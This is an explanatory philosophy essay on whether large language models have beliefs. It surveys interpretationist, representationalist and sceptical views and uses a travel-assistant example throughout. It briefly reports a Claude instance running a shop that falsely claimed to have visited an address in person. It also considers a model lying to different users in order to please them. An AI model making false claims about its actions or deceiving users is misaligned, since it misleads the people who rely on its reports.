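A thermostat turns the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. We could predict this by supposing that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder than that. If successful prediction is all that belief requires, thermostats have beliefs, and many people take this as proof that belief requires more. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita similarly argues that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

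Dennett's own example was even more extreme. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this only predicts that it won't move, which we already knew. An ascription has to give us predictions that we couldn't get as easily without it. The thermostat barely passes this test, because "it switches on below 19 degrees and off above 21" predicts everything that talk of its beliefs does. A chess computer passes more clearly. Hardly anyone can predict its next move from its program, but a decent player often can by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen.

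Dennett also pointed out that little connects the thermostat's supposed beliefs to rooms in particular. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other equipment. Suppose engineers let it see whether the occupants are shivering, hear complaints, and order fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, its behaviour would fit fewer other situations. Dennett thought that such additions could gradually turn a thermostat into a believer, with no sharp line between the two.

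Ascribing beliefs helps us predict a language agent much more than it helps us predict a thermostat. A simple rule such as "if the notice says cancelled, book the next train" predicts the travel assistant's booking, but not its message to the traveller, its refund request or its answer when she asks whether she can still have lunch with a friend on the 10:40. Ascribing to it the belief that the train is cancelled lets us predict all of these. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) draws a similar contrast with the chess computer, whose "beliefs" concern only the game. Language models have belief-like states about almost anything that people can put into words, and can combine them to reach new conclusions. Someone who finds it absurd to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat might therefore still accept ascribing them to the assistant, though the contrast doesn't show that the thermostat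 has none.

### Davidson's interpreter

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, asked how we could come to understand a speaker whose language we don't know at all. Suppose Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it isn't. We could work out what the sentence means if we knew what Kurt believed about the weather, or work out what he believes if we knew what the sentence means, but at the start we know neither.

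Davidson's solution was to assume that Kurt is mostly right about his surroundings and mostly consistent. If he is usually right about the rain, "Es regnet" probably means that it is raining. Once we have interpreted many sentences this way, we can identify particular mistakes. If Kurt says "Es regnet" while someone is watering the roof, we can conclude that he falsely believes that it is raining. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson thought we need it because we identify a belief partly by its connections to others. If we found a creature wrong about nearly everything, he argued, we would have no grounds for ascribing any particular belief to it.

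In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson argued that only a creature with a language can have beliefs. To have a belief, he said, a creature must understand that it might be mistaken, which requires grasping the difference between true and false belief. He thought a creature could grasp this difference only by interpreting what others say. On this view, dogs have no beliefs. Dennett disagreed, since we can predict dogs very well from the intentional stance.

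Language models have the ability that Davidson thought dogs lack, or something very like it. The travel assistant can interpret the traveller's complaint, acknowledge that the notice was out of date and explain how it came to be wrong. But Davidson also thought that words get their meaning through speakers' dealings with the things they talk about. In a 1990 essay on Alan Turing's test, he argued that typed conversation alone can't establish those dealings. This is more of a problem for a chatbot that only exchanges text than for an agent that checks live train times and buys tickets.

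### How the view differs from dispositionalism

Dispositionalists and interpretationists both look at what a system does and would do. A dispositionalist considers one belief at a time and asks whether the system has the tendencies that go with it, while an interpretationist assesses a whole set of beliefs and desires at once. If the assistant never mentioned cancellations to children, a dispositionalist would count this as a missing tendency, but an interpretationist might still ascribe the belief and add a desire not to upset them. If a system handled one fact perfectly and everything else at random, an interpretationist would have very little reason to ascribe even that one belief.

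Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, describes a mathematical version of this approach, based on a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. Like Ramsey, Savage derived both beliefs and desires from choices. If an agent's preferences are coherent enough, there is a probability measure *P* and a utility function *u* such that, for any two acts *f* and *g*, the agent prefers *f* to *g* exactly when

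Σ P(s) u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) u(g(s)).

Here *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, such as the 10:40 running or not, and *f(s)* is the outcome of act *f* in that state. We can call *P* the agent's degrees of belief. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pays to swap the 10:40 for the 9:15, then pays to swap back, and would keep doing so, because no *P* and *u* fit those choices. Real people and models are only roughly coherent, so an interpreter has to decide how close a fit is enough. Smolin and Wilder test experimentally whether language models' statements and choices fit together.

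### What ChatGPT wants

In *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well enough. The predictions should be accurate, cover a lot of behaviour, and be possible for people to work out. The ascribed beliefs and desires should be coherent and fairly simple, and ascribing them should not require dividing the system too finely into separate believers.

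A language model is easier to predict if we ascribe to it the desires that developers try to instil, which are to be helpful, honest and harmless, than if we suppose it wants only to produce likely text. To use the second approach, we would have to know which text is likely, and the easiest way to find out is to ask what a helpful assistant would write. The three desires let us predict that the travel assistant will warn the traveller about the cancellation. But if the booking company instructs it to recommend only one railway's trains, these desires alone don't let us predict that it will leave a rival's faster train off the list.

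Goldstein and Lederman's own proposal, "HHH+0", covers this case. It combines the desires to be helpful, honest and harmless with whatever goals the prompt specifies. They conclude that the running instances of a model have beliefs and desires but that the trained model itself does not, because its behaviour varies too much between conversations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are more tentative about whether language models have stable enough dispositions to count as having beliefs and desires.

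### Quasi-belief

The philosopher David Chalmers wants the predictive benefits of interpretationism without its theory of belief, which he thinks most philosophers reject. His paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* therefore introduces the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that P if we can interpret its behaviour, by an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes P. An interpretationist would call this belief. Chalmers leaves open whether it is, so people who disagree about whether the assistant believes that the 10:40 is cancelled can agree that it quasi-believes it.

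Even simple machines can have quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's remark that they are "cheap", with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has a map of the apartment. Congdon objects that the concept therefore misses what makes a language model different from ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, and that we will eventually need to know whether a given quasi-belief is a real belief. He also objects that telling a model to play a villain can immediately reverse its quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about a particular context than psychological states.

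Chalmers answers worries about instability by arguing that a consistent core is enough. A model may lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where its answers vary and still have a great many elsewhere. The villain is a harder case because its answers may be perfectly consistent until the user ends the game. We have to decide what we are interpreting before we can decide whether the villain's quasi-beliefs replaced the assistant's or only hid them.

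### Network, instance or persona

Suppose two travellers, Ana and Ben, consult the same travel assistant at eight in the morning, each through a separate instance of the same trained network. Ana's instance reads the railway's notice, tells her the 10:40 is cancelled and rebooks her on the 9:15. Ben's instance reads a station website that still lists the 10:40 as running, tells him it is on time and advises him to keep his booking.

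If the believer is the network, it believes both that the train is cancelled and that it isn't. Ascribing both beliefs doesn't help predict what a third traveller will hear, which depends on the page her instance reads. Chalmers also rejects the network as the believer because he regards a model as an abstract mathematical function, which might exist without anyone running it and doesn't change during a conversation. The network is a more plausible believer of facts learned in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, because every instance will probably give the same answer.

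If the instances are the believers, there are two believers and each is consistent. We can predict that Ben's instance will change its advice if he pastes in the railway's notice, and that Ana's will not. It doesn't matter that an instance may move between computers. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares an instance to an online shopping cart, which customers can use reliably although no single computer holds it.

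Companies sometimes switch a conversation from one model to another. Chalmers takes the believer to be the whole thread, the series of instances that inherit the same conversation. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a change of model produces a new mind. In their example, Claude writes a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" becomes active before the model starts the second line, and steers the line towards that ending. A model that took over after the second line's opening words, "His hunger", would receive the text without the earlier model's inner states, and might end the line with "habit" instead. This argument depends on inner representations, whereas an interpretationist would give more weight to whether Ana's assistant kept giving the same advice after the switch. If it did, that would favour Chalmers's view.

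Congdon extends the problem by imagining two models that take turns writing one token each. He expects that the result would still make sense, and suggests that if threads exist at all, each lasts for a single token. This division would be too fine for Goldstein and Lederman, because one token is rarely enough behaviour to reveal a belief, and treating each token as the work of a separate believer would discard the pattern that made it useful to ascribe beliefs.

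The remaining candidate for the believer is the persona. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the view that the characters in these conversations can have minds, in reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who regards the persisting character as an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin describe two ways for a persona to be the believer. The mind could be the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active, or the machinery in the network that produces that persona wherever it appears.

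On the second version, Ana and Ben were talking to the same mind, which has contradictory beliefs about the train. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a mind could have many independent branches, and that two branches disagreeing is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. The reply makes the view coherent, but we still need to track the branches separately to predict what either traveller will hear. The shared persona is more useful for predicting character. If Ana finds that the assistant readily admits its mistakes, Ben has reason to expect the same.

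Personas also matter because they can change during a conversation. Chalmers reports hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new entity, often with its own name, has emerged from their chats, and he calls this entity "Aura". Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation that had brought out such a persona in the model Qwen 3 32B and edited the stored activations from its earlier replies without changing the text. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model". On 12 other questions, the edit lowered the model's average score for Aura-like answers from 5.5 to 2.1 on a 0 to 9 scale. Beckmann and Butlin call these results preliminary, but the experiment suggests that a persona depends partly on inner states that the model carries forward from its earlier replies.

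HHH+0 would not have predicted Aura, because users can bring it out without asking for it. So Beckmann and Butlin think an interpretation based on personas would predict more. That interpretation would still be manageable if personas are few and distinct, but the evidence doesn't yet show that they are. In *The Assistant Axis*, three models played 275 roles, and between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation in their activations. This suggests that the roles have a fairly simple structure, but not that they fall into separate groups.

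Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether the believer is the instance or the persona. They acknowledge that a new persona keeps access to what the old one learned, much as Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain in 1848, kept his memories. If Ana's assistant turned into Aura, it could still tell her that the 10:40 was cancelled. The instance therefore seems the better candidate for beliefs picked up during a conversation, while a change of persona makes more difference to what the system appears to want and what it believes about itself.

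### Literal belief or useful fiction

We can predict what Sherlock Holmes will do by ascribing beliefs to him, but he doesn't exist. Shevlin distinguishes three positions on whether ascriptions to AI systems are any different. The first is that the systems are mindless machines, and that ascribing mental states to them is both false and inappropriate. The second is that the ascriptions are useful, as talk about fictional characters is, but not literally true. The third is that language models are minimal cognitive agents, with some real beliefs and desires and perhaps little else.

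The second position adapts the proposal in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) that we describe chatbots as playing characters. Shevlin's main objection is that a performance normally has a performer. We can predict what a character in a play will do because an author or actor with real beliefs worked it out. If nothing in a language model has beliefs, it is unclear why predictions about the chatbot's character succeed.

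One answer is that the beliefs belonged to the people who wrote the training text. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it, so nobody is the author of the whole. He thinks the comparison fits base models, which drift between voices, better than it fits assistants that keep to a role, take in new information and cooperate with other agents. The cancelled train is a difficulty for this answer, because no past writer decided what the assistant should say about this morning's 10:40. A defender of the fiction view can reply that past writers showed how people generally respond to cancellations. But the assistant still has to apply that pattern to a new fact, and an interpretationist would say that a system that does this reliably has a belief about the train.

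We can take some ascriptions of belief literally without accepting everything a model says about itself. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude instance run a small shop in its offices. It claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods. As Shevlin points out, these claims had no connection to anything the instance could do. Models also learn to talk about inner states from human writing, so they would probably talk about them whether or not they had any.

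Dennett rejected the comparison with fiction because he thought that belief ascriptions pick out real patterns. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held instead that beliefs are inner representations with the right structure and causes, so a system could be perfectly predictable from the intentional stance and have no beliefs. Shevlin suggests that the disagreement depends partly on what we want to explain. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cell, so a theory of vertebrate vision has to mention the vertebrate kind, but a theory of animal vision has to cover both. Similarly, language models probably lack some features of human belief, but they may share a broader kind of state with us.

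He also proposes treating belief as varying along several dimensions, including how well a state responds to evidence, how widely the system uses it in reasoning and how much emotion it carries. Human beliefs differ in these ways. Religious convictions often change slowly and carry strong feelings, while beliefs about where we left our glasses do neither. The assistant's state about the 10:40 would resemble the belief about the glasses. It responds to a correction and affects several decisions, but it usually disappears when the conversation ends.

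## The view that beliefs are representations inside the system

Fodor held that beliefs are stored representations, which are items inside a system that have meanings. On this view, called representationalism, the travel assistant believes that the 10:40 is cancelled only if something inside it means that the 10:40 is cancelled and plays the right causal part in its reasoning and actions. An interpretationist who can predict everything the assistant does has no need to look inside it, but Fodor thought this would leave open the main question of whether it has such a representation.

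### Fodor's picture

Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) revived a medieval idea that people think in a mental language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sums up his account of belief in a formula, which amounts to this:

X believes that *p* if and only if X has a mental representation that means that *p* and plays the role of a belief in X.

S plays that role if X reasons from it and it combines with X's desires to produce action. Philosophers often say, metaphorically, that S is then in X's "belief box". The same representation could play a different role, such as that of a desire, which explains how the traveller can first fear that the train is cancelled and then believe the same thing. For Fodor, thinking is a causal sequence of such representations. For example, one that means whales are mammals and another that means Moby Dick is a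 whale together cause a third that means Moby Dick is a mammal.

Fodor argued that these representations have reusable parts, as sentences do. Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can normally also think that John loves Mary, which is easy to explain if both thoughts contain the same parts in a different order. Other representationalists think that some beliefs are more like maps. If we move a mountain north on a map, its distance from the coast changes too, whereas we would have to correct a list of sentences one by one. Representationalism therefore doesn't depend on inner sentences, and a neural network could have beliefs on this view without containing any.

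### Same behaviour, different insides

Suppose two assistants always give the same answers and make the same bookings. In the first, the railway's notice produces a state that means the 10:40 is cancelled, and this state causes the new booking, the message and the refund request. The second, like Block's lookup machine, finds each response separately in a list. Representationalists say that only the first assistant believes the train is cancelled, because they take beliefs to be causes of behaviour, and the two assistants' behaviour has different causes. Damage would reveal the difference, since damage to the first assistant's state would affect all three responses, while an error in the second's list might affect only the refund request.

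Schwitzgebel's example of an alien counts against this view, since it seems natural to credit the alien with a belief about plaid dungarees even though its insides are nothing like ours. A representationalist can answer that we are assuming the alien has suitable representations and might change our minds if we found a lookup table inside it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that inner mechanisms also explain cases that dispositionalists merely describe. The philosopher David Lewis once held the inconsistent beliefs that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that people store beliefs in separate fragments and use different fragments at different times. They would say that Geraldine has stored two contradictory beliefs about whether her son smokes marijuana.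 This explains more than a list of her tendencies does, provided there is independent evidence for the separate stores. They think research on implicit bias provides some.

### Beliefs that nobody stored

Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Nobody has room to store all of these beliefs. Dennett's example was that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats. Hardly any of his readers had considered this before, but they would presumably have said that they believed it all along.

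Representationalists usually reply that we store some beliefs explicitly and hold others only implicitly, meaning that we could quickly work them out, though there is no sharp limit to what counts as quickly. Fodor confined his account to beliefs that are having an effect, so a belief about zebras' clothing needs no representation until it enters someone's reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that the distinction is testable, because retrieving a stored belief should take less time than inferring a new one. People should therefore agree faster that there are eight planets than that there are fewer than 127.

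Dennett also reported that the designer of one chess program said a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". An opponent could use this knowledge, but nothing in the rival program meant "get the queen out early". Fodor answered that a system can follow a rule without representing it. The program represents positions on the board, and its tendency to move the queen early results from how it processes them. Likewise, a travel assistant might tend to pick early trains without believing that they are better. If representationalists called every such tendency a belief, their view would be hard to distinguish from dispositionalism.

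### What makes an inner state about something

A number inside a network has meaning only if something gives it meaning, and Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against several accounts of what that would be. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

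On informational accounts, a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Li and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations alone whether each of the board's 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activations carried information about the board.

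Causal accounts hold that a state represents what reliably causes it, and Fodor added that the state must also affect what the system does. A model's activations for "cat" come from text that people wrote because of cats, so a long causal chain connects the activations to cats. Othello-GPT's states also meet Fodor's requirement. A probe could have computed the board from a record of the moves, even if the model never did. To check, researchers edited the activations to change a square's colour, and the model began to predict moves that suited the altered board.

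On structural accounts, a set of states represents a set of things when the relations among the states mirror those among the things, as on a map. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples of grids of 0s in which a single 1 lay to the north or east. GPT-3 could then identify 1s to the south and west, which suggests that it already had the four directions arranged correctly relative to one another. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from the model's answers. Gurnee and Tegmark examined Llama 2's internal activations for place names and found that they could be laid out as a recognisable map of the world. But structure alone can't determine what a state is about, since many different things share the same structure.

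On teleosemantic accounts, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it gets that function from a history of selection. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and evolution kept it because it helped them catch flies. Training similarly keeps the weights that reduce a model's errors, so Othello-GPT's states arguably have the function of tracking the board. Unlike mutations, changes to the weights are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes no difference. A more serious doubt is that training a model to predict the next token might select only for states that track words. Millière and Buckner discuss the reply that post-training rewards factual accuracy and so selects for states that track the world.

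Each of these accounts must allow for mistakes. If a frog's "fly" state sometimes responds to bees, a simple causal account implies that the state represents flies-or-bees and is never wrong. In teleosemantics, the state's function is to detect flies, so responding to a bee is a mistake. Fodor proposed a different solution in 1987, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the asymmetric dependency theory. A painted mule can make us think "zebra", but only because zebras do, and zebras would still do so if painted mules didn't. The thought therefore represents zebras, and it is mistaken when a painted mule causes it.

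Researchers can look for such mistakes in a model. Suppose it writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether its activations encode the subject as plural, then changing them to encode it as singular. If the model now writes a singular verb, there is good reason to think it had misrepresented the subject.

### From representation to belief

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world. They acknowledge contrary evidence, such as a finding that Othello-GPT chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules. They also accept that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of the same conditions, but to a lesser degree. They think it is still an open question whether models have beliefs, because a belief also has to work with desires to guide action.

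Some evidence suggests that models can do this. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. Mei and colleagues found that ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous offers if it had already played the other role. Coding agents also write plans, follow them and try something else when a test fails.

Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate mainly because a small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model does. If the assistant's representation of the cancellation led it to rebook the traveller under one wording and ignore the problem under another, it would be unclear whether the representation played the role of a belief. They consider two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The second is that a model may have one constant goal, such as pleasing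 the user, and tell different users different things to achieve it, in which case inconsistent answers would be a sign of lying. The second reply needs independent evidence of the goal, because otherwise it could explain away any inconsistency.

Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that users set an agent's goals and that each session starts from a blank slate. The point about memory is weaker for agents that keep records between sessions. Overall, they expect the matter to be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a model.

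### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why the usual ways of measuring belief don't carry over to language models. One way to elicit a person's degree of belief is to pay her according to the number *x* that she reports. She receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If her real degree of belief is *p*, she expects on average

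1 − p + 2px − x²

dollars, which is greatest when *x* = *p*, so it pays her to be honest. A language model can't collect the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, and give four conditions for calling it belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

The state should be accurate, meaning that it mostly marks true sentences as true where we would expect the model to know the answer. Accuracy matters because beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well, and true beliefs do this better than false ones. The test has to use settled facts, such as the capital of France, not questions like whether humans have free will. Azaria and Mitchell used a truth probe to identify one state that passed at first but failed once the test included negated sentences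 such as "Penguins cannot fly". In Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier tests on common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probe had apparently found something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

Coherence requires the state to follow the rules of logic and probability, and to treat different wordings of the same claim alike. Otherwise we couldn't say how the model takes the world to be. A state that gave 0.9 to "the 10:40 is cancelled" and 0.6 to "the 10:40 is not cancelled" would be incoherent, because the two numbers should add up to 1. Coherence is not enough by itself, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be roughly coherent.

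Uniformity means we can read the state the same way whatever the subject. This matters because we most want to know what a model believes when we don't know the answer ourselves, and we couldn't use a method that worked only for cities to learn what a model believes about job candidates. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separated true from false seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements, even when both were about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity and think better methods may find a common pattern. They also allow that a model could track truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth.

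Finally, the model has to use the state as a belief when it produces its output. A state could be accurate, coherent and uniform and still have no effect on anything. Suppose researchers find a state in the travel assistant that reliably marks which trains are cancelled. If they change its value for the 10:40 to "running" and the assistant still books the 9:15 and sends the same message, the assistant isn't acting on that state.

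### How use leads back to action

It is fairly easy to test whether a model uses a representation of grammar. If researchers change its representation of "people" from plural to singular, it should start to prefer "is" to "are" as the next word. With beliefs, the result we should expect depends on the system's goals. Suppose researchers reverse a booking assistant's representations of which of two trains is cancelled. A helpful assistant and a saboteur should then make opposite bookings, so we can't tell whether the system responded as a believer would unless we know which of them it is.

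Chisholm's objection to defining belief by behaviour therefore also applies to defining it by representations inside the network. To show that a state meets the use condition, a representationalist has to study how the system acts in many situations and what it is trying to achieve, as a dispositionalist would.

The two views still disagree about a system that has all the right tendencies but no inner state that meets the conditions. A dispositionalist could say that it has beliefs, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that saying so would be useful. They proposed looking inside models partly because there was so little behaviour to study in those of 2024. There is much more to study in an agent that changes bookings, requests refunds and answers questions, so researchers can now alter a candidate belief and check whether all these behaviours change together.

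## The view that language models have no beliefs

The travel assistant wrote that the 10:40 was cancelled, but sceptics deny that it believed this. They give quite different reasons, and someone who rejects one may still accept another.

### Predicting words and checking the world

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, then asks a simple chatbot the same question. Both answer "Burundi". Bob could look at a map, ask somebody or argue the point, and he would change his mind if he turned out to be wrong. The network inside the chatbot only computes which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "the country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The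 same network will continue "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little", even though that phrase states no fact for it to know.

On this view, crediting the bare network with beliefs is a category mistake, like crediting an encyclopedia with them. The chatbot built around the network at least does something, so it is the right kind of thing to have beliefs. But Shanahan holds that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world, which a simple chatbot can't do. He proposes describing chatbots as playing characters so that people can use words like "believes" without being misled.

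Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a system built on next-word prediction could never believe anything. He rejects this reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). His concern was when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and then change what they say and do. A person asked whether a nearby pot is full of water can walk over, look inside and tell us, but a simple chatbot can't. Shanahan accepts that the word needs fewer caveats as developers add vision, then tools such as web search, and finally a real or simulated body.

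Today's agents fit much of this description. When the travel assistant checks the railway's website, it does something close to looking in the pot, and what it finds changes what it does next. The same is true of the agent that bought the ticket from Mumbai to Pune.

In 2022 Shanahan considered a chatbot that consulted a reliable website and updated itself to match. He thought talk of belief would be more compelling for such a system, but still urged caution, because it lacks our evolutionary history and did not learn language by living among other speakers. He was also cautious about SayCan, a robot in which a language model proposed useful actions and a separate module judged from the sensors which of them were possible. This was partly because SayCan could carry out only a few simple tasks in a controlled setting. That reason is much weaker now that agents buy tickets and write large programs.

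Some of Shanahan's doubts remain. The assistant can't walk to the platform to see whether the notice is right. Vision doesn't automatically solve the problem either, because a system that labels a picture "dog" may be responding to the kennel in the picture rather than the dog. But most people who believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda have never been to either country and rely on what others wrote. His argument therefore works well against a bare network, but much less well against an agent that looks things up and acts on the results.

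### Belief and the norm of truth

If you believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, you have made a mistake, but you can imagine it without making one. Many philosophers conclude that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, and some add that we ought to believe only what is true. Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, argues from such norms that language models have no beliefs.

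Some philosophers deny that belief has any norm. Others accept one only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, as part of what the word "belief" means. A third group thinks the norm makes real demands on believers. Hernandez Flowerman argues that if either of the last two groups is right, the structure of language models leaves them unable to have beliefs or intentions. The argument doesn't apply if belief has no norm.

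Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, explain how a model's training could exempt it from norms of rationality. If a model has learned only from text, the sole function of its internal states is to help predict that text. Suppose most of the text about a railway was written before the timetable changed. A false representation of the timetable might then predict the text better than a true one, and it would be fulfilling its function. Hofweber and colleagues call a system like this arational, meaning that norms of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the norms do apply to her and she violates them.

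They restrict this conclusion to models trained only to predict text. Post-training that rewards truthful answers makes truth part of what a model's internal states are for, so a false state is defective. A camera that connects a model to its surroundings could have the same effect. So could training on text that developers chose because it was true, though text that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough.

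A model whose states are supposed to be true should also be consistent, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true. Consistency isn't required of a model that only has to predict text from the internet, since that text contradicts itself.

Hofweber and colleagues extend this argument to degrees of belief, which they calculate from the model's probabilities for the next words. We ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the answers that affirm *p*, such as "yes" and "indeed", to get A. The probabilities of all the answers that deny it add up to D. Then

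degree of belief in p = A / (A + D)

If the assistant affirms that the 10:40 is cancelled with a total probability of 0.63, denies it with 0.07 and answers evasively with 0.30, its degree of belief is 0.63/0.70, or 0.9. The method would fail for a model that could lie, because it measures belief only through the model's answers.

Degrees of belief that aim at truth should obey the rules of probability. To see why, we can score them by taking the difference between each degree of belief and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, then squaring the differences and adding them up. Lower scores are better. Suppose the assistant gives 0.7 to the train being cancelled and 0.5 to its not being cancelled. These should add up to 1 but don't. Lowering both by 0.1 gives a better score whatever has happened to the train:

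| Degrees of belief (cancelled, not cancelled) | Score if the train is cancelled | Score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for any degrees of belief that break the rules of probability, there are others that obey the rules and are more accurate in every possible case. A model that aims at truth therefore has the same reason as a person to follow the rules.

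Hofweber and colleagues doubt that norms about changing beliefs over time apply to language models yet. Engineers who edit or retrain a model alter it without giving it a reason to change its mind, and it is unclear what would count as evidence for the model. This argument is more convincing for facts stored in the weights than for the assistant's view of the 10:40. An assistant that reads a correction, withdraws its claim and cites the correction as its reason seems to be responding to evidence.

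It is also hard to tell whether a model fails to meet these norms. An inconsistent model may be irrational, or it may have accurately learned inconsistent training text. To separate these explanations, the same researchers trained a new model on partly artificial text whose inconsistency they could control. The model's probabilities followed the degree of inconsistency in the text.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this reply. Human raters can reward only what they think is true, so training may aim a model's states at human opinion instead of truth. Someone who thinks the norm makes real demands on believers may also object that a thermometer is supposed to be accurate but has no obligations. The reply therefore works better if the norm is simply part of the concept of belief.

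Hofweber and colleagues may exclude too much when they deny beliefs to models trained only on text. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and accurate representations were useful as a means to that. If a state can't be a belief because selection favoured it as a means to something else, many of the human states we call beliefs might not count either.

### Whether the outputs mean anything

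An ant whose trail happens to spell out a sentence hasn't used the sentence, and neither has a parrot trained to repeat it. Grindrod (2024) asks whether the same is true of language models. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye think that the models' outputs, at least, are just as meaningless. If "the 10:40 is cancelled" means nothing when the assistant produces it, the assistant can't be expressing a belief, and its fluent answers are no evidence that it has one.

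*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues from two premises. The first is that words mean something on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Most people would still judge her statement false. If they are right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

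Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the same holds for words in general. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car if the speaker is using British English, but not if she is using Canadian English. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and could mean different things in infinitely many languages. Conventions narrow the possibilities, but the speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply.

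The second premise is that language models lack these intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models that learn from text alone have no information about the things words refer to, and so can't intend to refer to them. They add that the way models learn and process text gives the models no other suitable attitudes. They accept that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what a model writes.

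This second premise assumes much of what is in dispute. Suppose a traveller asks the assistant whether she can bring a bat on the train. It tells her that bats go in the luggage rack, and it reserves space for sports equipment rather than a pet. We would use the same kind of evidence to find out which sort of bat Sita had in mind. Anyone who thinks this behaviour can show what the assistant believes will probably think it can also show what the assistant intends. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) likewise argues that, given the evidence that language models have beliefs, we shouldn't dismiss the possibility that they have intentions. The point about learning only from text is also weaker for models that learn from images too.

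Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but argues that they are meaningful within a game of make-believe. Similarly, a reader could enjoy a story about three bears spelled out by natural cracks in a rock, although nobody wrote it. The cracks serve as a prop, an object that guides what people imagine, like a doll in a children's game.

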